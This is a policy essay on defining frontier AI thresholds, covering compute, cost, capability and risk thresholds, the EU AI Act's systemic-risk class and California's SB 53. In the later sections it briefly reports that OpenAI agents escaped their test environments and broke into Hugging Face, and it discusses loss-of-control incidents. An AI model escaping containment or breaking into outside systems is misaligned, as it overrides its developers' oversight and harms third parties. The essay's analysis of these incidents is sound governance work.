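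In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a model now had to meet both tests, when meeting either had previously been enough. He expected the price of 10²⁶ operations to drop below $100 million within the year, after which only the cost floor would matter. *Legal Considerations* put the current price above $100 million, so the two differed on when the cost floor would start to determine coverage, but agreed that the price was falling. Mowshowitz conceded that the practical effect might be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. The cost floor made coverage easy to predict, since a company knows what it is about to spend. But it measures the developer's budget, and as computing gets cheaper the same budget buys a more capable model.

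Other definitions change as the field advances. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that developers have widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The EU's AI Act likewise defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. A comparison with today's best model can change during training, because rivals may release models the developer didn't expect. The Forum's 12-month delay reduces this problem. If a company plans to launch within a year, every model in the comparison is already on the market, and the only unknown is how well its own model will do. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes another weakness of time-based definitions: if progress slowed, very few systems would qualify, although the rest could be just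 as dangerous as before.

A statute could also name a test and a score, but the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 refer to performance or benchmarks without doing so. The closest proposal comes from industry. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

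Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually appear, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words (in practice, fragments of words). A developer can calculate perplexity as soon as the model exists, and can forecast it before training because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which scaling laws predict fairly well. For the same reason, perplexity measures dangerous ability no better than loss does. Any score named in law is also subject to Goodhart's Law, which *Legal Considerations* quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer could stop just below the limit on the named test while the model's other abilities kept growing, and scores contain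 error even when no one games them.

Developers get the earliest warning from a compute threshold, such as the provisional 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ only creates a presumption of high capability, which a company can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The company knows before training that it will have to make this case, though not whether it will succeed. The presumption also makes the company pay to measure its model's ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some such filter, developers would have to run expensive safety tests on every new model, which only the largest developers could afford.

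Legislators can leave the choice of threshold to an agency. Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to define "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting and to update it regularly, with the 10²⁶ figure applying until the department did so. The final SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency set new compute figures from 2027, but not change the $100 million floor or choose a different measure. Developers can read the regulation in force, but they have to guess what it will be when a long project ends. Under Executive Order 14409, they cannot read even the current level because it is classified.

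Finally, a regulator can designate a single model. The European Commission can place a model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in the class. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users, so a developer cannot be sure whether its model belongs in the class until the Commission decides. Designation works well for unusual models that a compute threshold misses, and it is practical while there are few models to examine.

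### Deriving a level from a tolerable risk

None of these methods settles where the threshold should be. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the current compute thresholds. *Legal Considerations* partly explains the choice of 10²⁶. It was about twice the compute used for the largest models, so models at that level would be unfamiliar. That explains why a regulator might examine such models, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous.

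*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a more principled method. It starts with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may become. Other industries have such limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and the British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

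Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout costing more than $1 billion. Analysts believe that 20 criminal groups would use the model to attack a power grid, each about once in 20 years, which makes about one attempt a year in total. The model is therefore allowed to raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.1 points. A model that can find software flaws but not exploit them might raise it by 0.02 points, while a model that can also turn the flaws into working attacks might raise it by 0.5. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to write working attacks. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attempts, the more capable model would add only 0.05 points, and the developer could release it.

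The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of groups. If there are 200 such groups rather than 20, there are ten attempts a year, and even the model that only finds flaws adds 0.2 points and exceeds the limit. Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the main objection to their own proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

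Koessler and colleagues also discuss the objection that a company wanting to release a model has a reason to underestimate its risk. A regulator could check the estimates itself, or require the company to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that none of them can steer the overall estimate. Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has countless effects for which its makers are not responsible. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators would have to say which effects count, perhaps starting with single events that cause large-scale harm.

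People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits on the annual probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this judgement implicitly whenever they release a model. That seems a good answer to the charge that risk thresholds introduce an uncomfortable moral choice, though it doesn't help anyone make the choice.

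The method is useful even when the numbers are rough. It lets a regulator compare dangers in the same units. With separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, a regulator may unintentionally tolerate very different numbers of deaths from each. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. The method also requires analysts to consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how probable that was, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary.

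They conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that companies should base decisions mainly on capability tests, whose results are less uncertain. This caution seems right, because changing one guess by a factor of ten can move the threshold from one ability to another. This sensitivity also means that a threshold derived from risk estimates reflects the attackers and defences of a particular year.

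### How a level ages

If better methods make training g times more efficient each year, a capability level that once took C operations to reach takes C/gᵗ after t years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a nine-month doubling time for efficiency, which makes g equal to 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. The true rate is uncertain, so the table also includes a slower and a faster rate, all for a level that initially took 10²⁶ operations.

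| Yearly gain (g) | Operations needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²² | 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, a model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $700,000 to train five years later, even if computing became no cheaper. To keep a compute threshold at the same level of ability, a regulator would have to lower it by about 60% every year. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ operations, then after five years a model just below it would perform like one that had originally needed 10²⁸.

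The formula simplifies by treating progress as smooth and equal across all abilities, and it leaves out gains that come after training. *Beyond Training* suggests an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ when the model can reason at length or try many times.

A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable small models. It also catches more large ones, because developers keep increasing their training budgets. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk. Neither raising nor lowering the threshold would correct both over-inclusion and under-inclusion.

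SB 1047's cost floor would have aged faster still. Suppose that $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations at the start and that the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same money buys four times as many operations, and at the middle rate each does the work of about 40 earlier ones. A model just under the floor would then match one that had originally needed about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, and the law would not apply to it. (The bill's adjustment for inflation would have raised the floor a little further.)

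A fixed capability level avoids these errors because it applies to any model with the ability, however little the model cost to develop. But more models cross it every year, and those already above it keep their abilities. A class that began with three or four large companies could eventually include universities and small firms. As long as the ability remains dangerous, a cheap model that can cause a blackout belongs in the class as much as an expensive one does. Wiener's critics saw the growth of the class as a defect in the equivalence clause, but it is a defect only if the ability has stopped being dangerous, for instance because software maintainers have fixed the flaws that such models can find.

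A threshold defined relative to the frontier keeps the regulated class small, because older models leave it as better ones appear. Suppose that in 2026 only one model can break into a typical hospital's network. By 2028, 50 better models exist and the 2026 model no longer counts as frontier. It can still break into a hospital network that nobody has updated, and far more people may have a copy of the model by then.

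Whether the level should follow the frontier or stay fixed depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers are worried about abilities that nobody has yet seen, the level should follow the frontier, where such abilities are likely to appear first. If they are worried about a known ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the level should stay fixed until that ability becomes less dangerous. A law with both aims probably needs two levels. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise discusses whether compute thresholds should rise over time to follow the frontier, or fall because dangerous abilities will spread to smaller models. One answer is to raise the threshold as long as tests find nothing dangerous, and to start lowering it once they do.

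### Supercomputers and encryption keys

The United States has tried to regulate fast-improving technology with numerical limits before. In the 1990s it controlled supercomputer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, sales to a group of countries that included China and Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Commercial computers soon reached these limits, and the Clinton administration raised them repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers, as *Legal Considerations* recounts. In 1997 Congress slowed the process by requiring the president to report to it and then wait 180 days before raising one of the limits. In January 2002 President George W. Bush announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS. That was 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers, an increase of about 1.7-fold a year,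 slower than the 2.5-fold yearly gain in training efficiency.

Raising the threshold did not keep the controls effective, because MTOPS also stopped being a useful measure. It described the theoretical speed of a single machine, but buyers learned to link many ordinary processors into a cluster that could do a supercomputer's work. *Legal Considerations* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". Training compute could also become a less useful measure if more of a model's ability comes from computation that users pay for after release.

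The limits on encryption aged differently. Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker without the key can try every possible one. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In the early 1990s American companies could export software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but the government treated stronger encryption as a munition. At the end of 1996 it began to allow 56-bit keys if the exporter promised to build in a way to recover them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government dropped limits on key length for most commercial products in January 2000.

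The limit on key length was very clear, since any programmer could count the bits before writing the software. It failed because it stayed the same while attackers' computers improved, so companies that obeyed it sold their foreign customers less protection every year. Some software still supported the weak keys after the law ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some browsers and websites fall back on export-grade keys from the 1990s.

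### How American law slows or blocks an update

Congress amends statutes slowly, so American laws often leave technical definitions to agencies. To change one, an agency usually has to follow a procedure called notice and comment, which *Legal Considerations* describes. The agency publishes the proposed change, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. The process takes from several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. If an update took 18 months and training efficiency doubled every nine months, the compute needed to reach a given capability level would fall to a quarter of its original amount before the new rule appeared.

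Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule against selling certain advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline by statute. Companies and researchers often know things about a proposed definition that the agency does not, such as which harmless models it would catch, and a faster process gives them less chance to point these out. A president can rewrite an executive order without notice and comment, but a successor can revoke it just as easily, which is how Executive Order 14110 ended.

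An update that survives this procedure may still fail in court. For decades, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency only as far as they find its reasoning persuasive.

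*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose the definition that better fit the statute.

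"Frontier model" is at least as open to argument as "small". If Congress enacted the May 2024 text of SB 1047 as federal law, and an agency then announced that 10²⁵ operations in 2027 were equivalent to 10²⁶ in 2024, a developer could argue that the statute gave no agency the power to decide this. Congress can prevent this by expressly authorising an agency to define the term, because *Loper Bright* does not affect powers that Congress has clearly granted. But legislators cannot always foresee which words will become ambiguous as the technology changes.

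Under a separate rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for powers over matters of great economic or political significance, and broad wording may not be enough. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), when it struck down limits on power plant emissions. *Legal Considerations* imagines a licensing law that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security define the technical conditions for frontier models. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, and then it tries to switch to a capability threshold. A sceptical court might rule that Congress never clearly approved a licensing regime based on less objective criteria. The bureau could then still adjust its compute figure but could not replace it, which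 it would most need to do if compute became obsolete as a measure, as MTOPS did.

Congress cannot solve this by giving an agency unlimited discretion, because the nondelegation doctrine requires a statute to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is currently easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. But some justices want a stricter version. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details.

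The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. Such a statute would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it named the harms the definition should address and expressly allowed the agency to change both the measure and the threshold number.

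## The European Union's systemic-risk category

The EU's AI Act expressly empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change both the measure and the threshold that bring a model into a regulated class. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it. The heaviest duties on models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

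The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. The model must have taken more than 10²³ operations to train and be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech still does not qualify, because the AI Act requires competence at a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

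### Two routes into the class

The first route into the systemic-risk category under Article 51 is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's guidelines confirm that this is not a fixed level. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether matching them in only one area, such as finding software flaws, is enough.

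Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, to evaluate these capabilities, but the Commission does not appear to have specified any. Meanwhile, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to have them. The Commission can change this figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block within three months. The figure in the official text was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026.

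The second route is designation by the Commission. Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the first route requires.

| What the criteria concern | Annex XIII criteria |
|---|---|
| Resources that went into the model | (a) number of parameters; (b) quality or size of the training data; (c) training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy |
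| Type of model | (d) kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences |
| Capability | (e) results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use |
| Reach | (f) impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU; (g) number of registered end-users |

Only criterion (e) directly concerns what a model can do. The first three concern what went into building it, and the last two concern how many customers it has. A mediocre model could therefore qualify for designation because thousands of companies depend on it and a single fault would affect them all. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software around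 a model that gives it tools and organises its work).

Designating a model purely for its number of users fits awkwardly with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider could argue in court that the danger was unrelated to such capabilities. The Commission could reply that Article 51 expressly mentions "an impact" as an alternative to capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory passages, supports the Commission's reply because it lists reach as a separate reason to consider that a model presents systemic risks.

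### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the requirement, or once it becomes known that the model will. Under the guidelines, a company should estimate its compute before the main training run starts, so it can notify the Commission before the model exists. The company gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the company must keep counting, because later training adds to the same total. For example, a company that uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on the main run and then decides to use another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve the model has to notify the Commission, since the total will reach 1.1 × 10²⁵.

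A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts from scaling laws. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The duties apply unless and until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if the finished model does much better than forecast.

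In the Commission's view, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks, and so stays in the category, even if its provider has added filters or plans to. The filters do count towards the provider's duty to reduce those risks. On this reading, the first route into the category is a capability threshold rather than a risk threshold.

Some models can leave the systemic-risk category more easily than others. The provider of a model that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new reasons. Article 52 contains no such procedure for a model that entered the category because of its training compute and has since fallen far behind the frontier, even though that model would no longer seem to meet the definition of high-impact capabilities.

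### Duties and risk tiers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documentation. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, adds duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the general duties unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk. None of these rules requires the Commission's permission before release.

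Article 55 does not specify which abilities are dangerous or what a provider should do when it finds them. Providers can answer those questions by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under its Measure 4.1, a provider defines "risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though a provider can add other factors, such as the model's propensities. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached.

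For cyberattacks, a provider might place a model in the first tier if it can find known types of flaws in small programs, in the second if it can turn such flaws into working attacks, and in the third if it can break into a well-defended network without help. A provider whose current model is in the first tier already has to describe the second. The provider uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether development or release can go ahead. The Code also lets a provider use other criteria for risks that do not suit tiers.

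The EU's most specific capability thresholds are therefore those that companies write for themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that this leaves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees models, enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. Two companies could put the same ability in different tiers, or disagree about when they have tested enough. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help the office spot an unusually lenient tier, but the office would still have to judge for itself where the tier belongs.

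The Code has also become more important than its drafters may have intended. Article 55 lets providers rely on it until a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard, is available. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Unlike the Code, such a standard would give providers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Providers who reject the Code must show compliance by other means, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access.

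### One model in both classes

The Act's high-risk class applies to AI systems and depends on their intended purpose. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a software firm uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. The model is in the systemic-risk class, so its maker must assess whether it could, for example, help someone attack a power grid, even if every customer uses it for hiring. The ranking program is in the high-risk class, so the firm must manage the risk of discrimination, keep records and allow for human oversight. If the firm switched to a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the program would still be high-risk, although the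 model would probably not be in the systemic-risk class. If the firm used the large model to write advertisements, only the model's maker would have these special duties. A company that made both the model and the ranking program would have both sets of duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the high-risk class depend even more clearly on purpose. An AI system now performs a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger would perform a safety function, but software that assigns lifts to shorten the queue would not, even if the same model ran both.

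The omnibus also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule by supplying a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. The ban therefore depends partly on a provider's safeguards, unlike the systemic-risk classification.

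The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to the readiness of standards. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The omnibus did not change the systemic-risk threshold, and enforcement of the rules for models began on schedule.

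### Enforcement since August 2026

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

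The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). When asked in September about OpenAI's agents escaping their test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

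The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November.

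Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list, designated any model or announced that it had accepted a rebuttal. Staffing may be one reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

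Some very capable models may fall outside the category, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this is a structural gap. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test, so the danger arose before any sale of the models. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap for models that a company releases, because they treat the main training run as the start of the model's life and require risk assessment from then on. But a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research could argue that it never became a provider of that model.

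### Compute and capability in practice

Read literally, Article 51 puts a model in the class as soon as it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, however little compute its training used. But according to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, only the amount of training compute can currently trigger the duty to notify.

| Training compute | Ability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
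| Above 10²⁵ | Matches the best models | The provider notifies the Commission, and the model is in the class |
| Above 10²⁵ | Well behind the best | The model is in the class unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| Below 10²⁵ | Matches the best models | The model meets the definition, but its provider has no duty to notify |
| Below 10²⁵ | Well behind the best, but widely used | The model enters only if the Commission designates it |

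The case in the third row matters most for safety, and it will become more common as training methods improve. A company in this case has duties under Article 55, but it can easily persuade itself that its model falls just short of the most advanced ones. The Commission, with its small staff, would have to find the model, test it and establish that it belongs in the systemic-risk category.

Compute also influences decisions that are supposed to be about ability. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission considers both benchmark scores and how far the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A developer that used 10²⁶ operations to train a weak model would therefore find it harder to rebut the presumption than one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ to train an equally weak model.

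The rule for modified models also relies on training compute. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning that adds 1% would use 3 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold, even if it made the model much better at attacking computer networks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

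The Commission uses training compute to identify general-purpose models because providers can estimate it fairly easily, though its guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It wrote the guidelines after taking advice on how to categorise models from a pool of experts at its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply, and may use benchmarks in future.

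A policy paper in the document collection of artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for faster change, warning that hundreds of models may exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute within a few years, compared with a handful when the Act passed. It recommends updating the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, exploring capability-based thresholds, and announcing that the extra duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. Of these changes, only a capability-based threshold would cover a small model that performs as well as the best ones.

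## American state laws and the bills that follow them

California's *SB 53* also lets companies define which levels of ability are dangerous, but the state can fine a large developer that ignores its own definitions. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its design. Federal lawmakers have proposed replacing all three laws, and in December 2026 California legislators introduced two stricter bills.

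### Compute and revenue come first

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. A start-up that spends 10²⁴ operations adapting another company's 2 × 10²⁶-operation model therefore does not appear to qualify.

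A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a new company could raise $5 billion, train a model using 10²⁷ operations before selling anything, and still not count as large.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents to the state. A large developer must also "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for judging whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", the safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively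 in-house.

The law thus does not use capability thresholds to decide which models it covers, and a model that excels at hacking but took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls outside it. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Under the law, companies' thresholds should address catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful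 human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

This wording treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. Expert help for a person making a nerve agent falls under the definition, but an attack on a power grid arguably does not if a gang directs the model through each step, because that direction could count as human oversight. The definition also gives no probability, unlike the risk thresholds used in aviation. Each company has to decide for itself what level of ability makes such a disaster foreseeable.

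Earlier drafts defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments folded this term into "catastrophic risk" and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three favour compute over capability tests, so the department may find it hard to recommend a capability threshold even if compute becomes a poor guide to ability.

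### What publication does to a company threshold

The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, contained quite different kinds of threshold. One of Anthropic's was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of OpenAI's was for models that speed up AI research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One of Google DeepMind's was for models that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.

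Only Google DeepMind's threshold contains a number, and applying it would require estimating what such an attack costs without the model. None of the three thresholds includes a test and a passing score, so in Kaplow's terms they are standards rather than rules.

Before SB 53, these commitments were voluntary. Now a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The law also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

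How much SB 53 binds a company depends on how the company words its framework. If the framework promises a filter for attack code on every model above the cyber threshold, releasing such a model without the filter breaks the law, but if it only promises to consider a filter, the same release may be lawful. A vague threshold is much easier to defend in court than a precise one, because the Attorney General has a harder time proving that the company violated it. SB 53 may therefore discourage companies from making their published thresholds precise enough to be useful.

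A company can also change its thresholds without asking the state, but it must publish the new framework and explain its reasons within 30 days of a material change. As the statute is written, a company whose new model crosses a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. Having to justify the change publicly may still deter companies, especially while competitors and journalists read the frameworks closely.

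The fines are unlikely to deter large companies. A single $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the large tier and a far smaller share for the largest, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties per day, so a prosecutor might count several violations at once. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, not a smaller frontier developer that skips its report.

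### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it was unclear whether this duty applied to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It says much of what the public knows about that year's loss-of-control incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

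Most clauses of the definition require serious harm. Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The list of catastrophic conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the break-in at a model-sharing website probably did not cause damage on the scale the definition requires.

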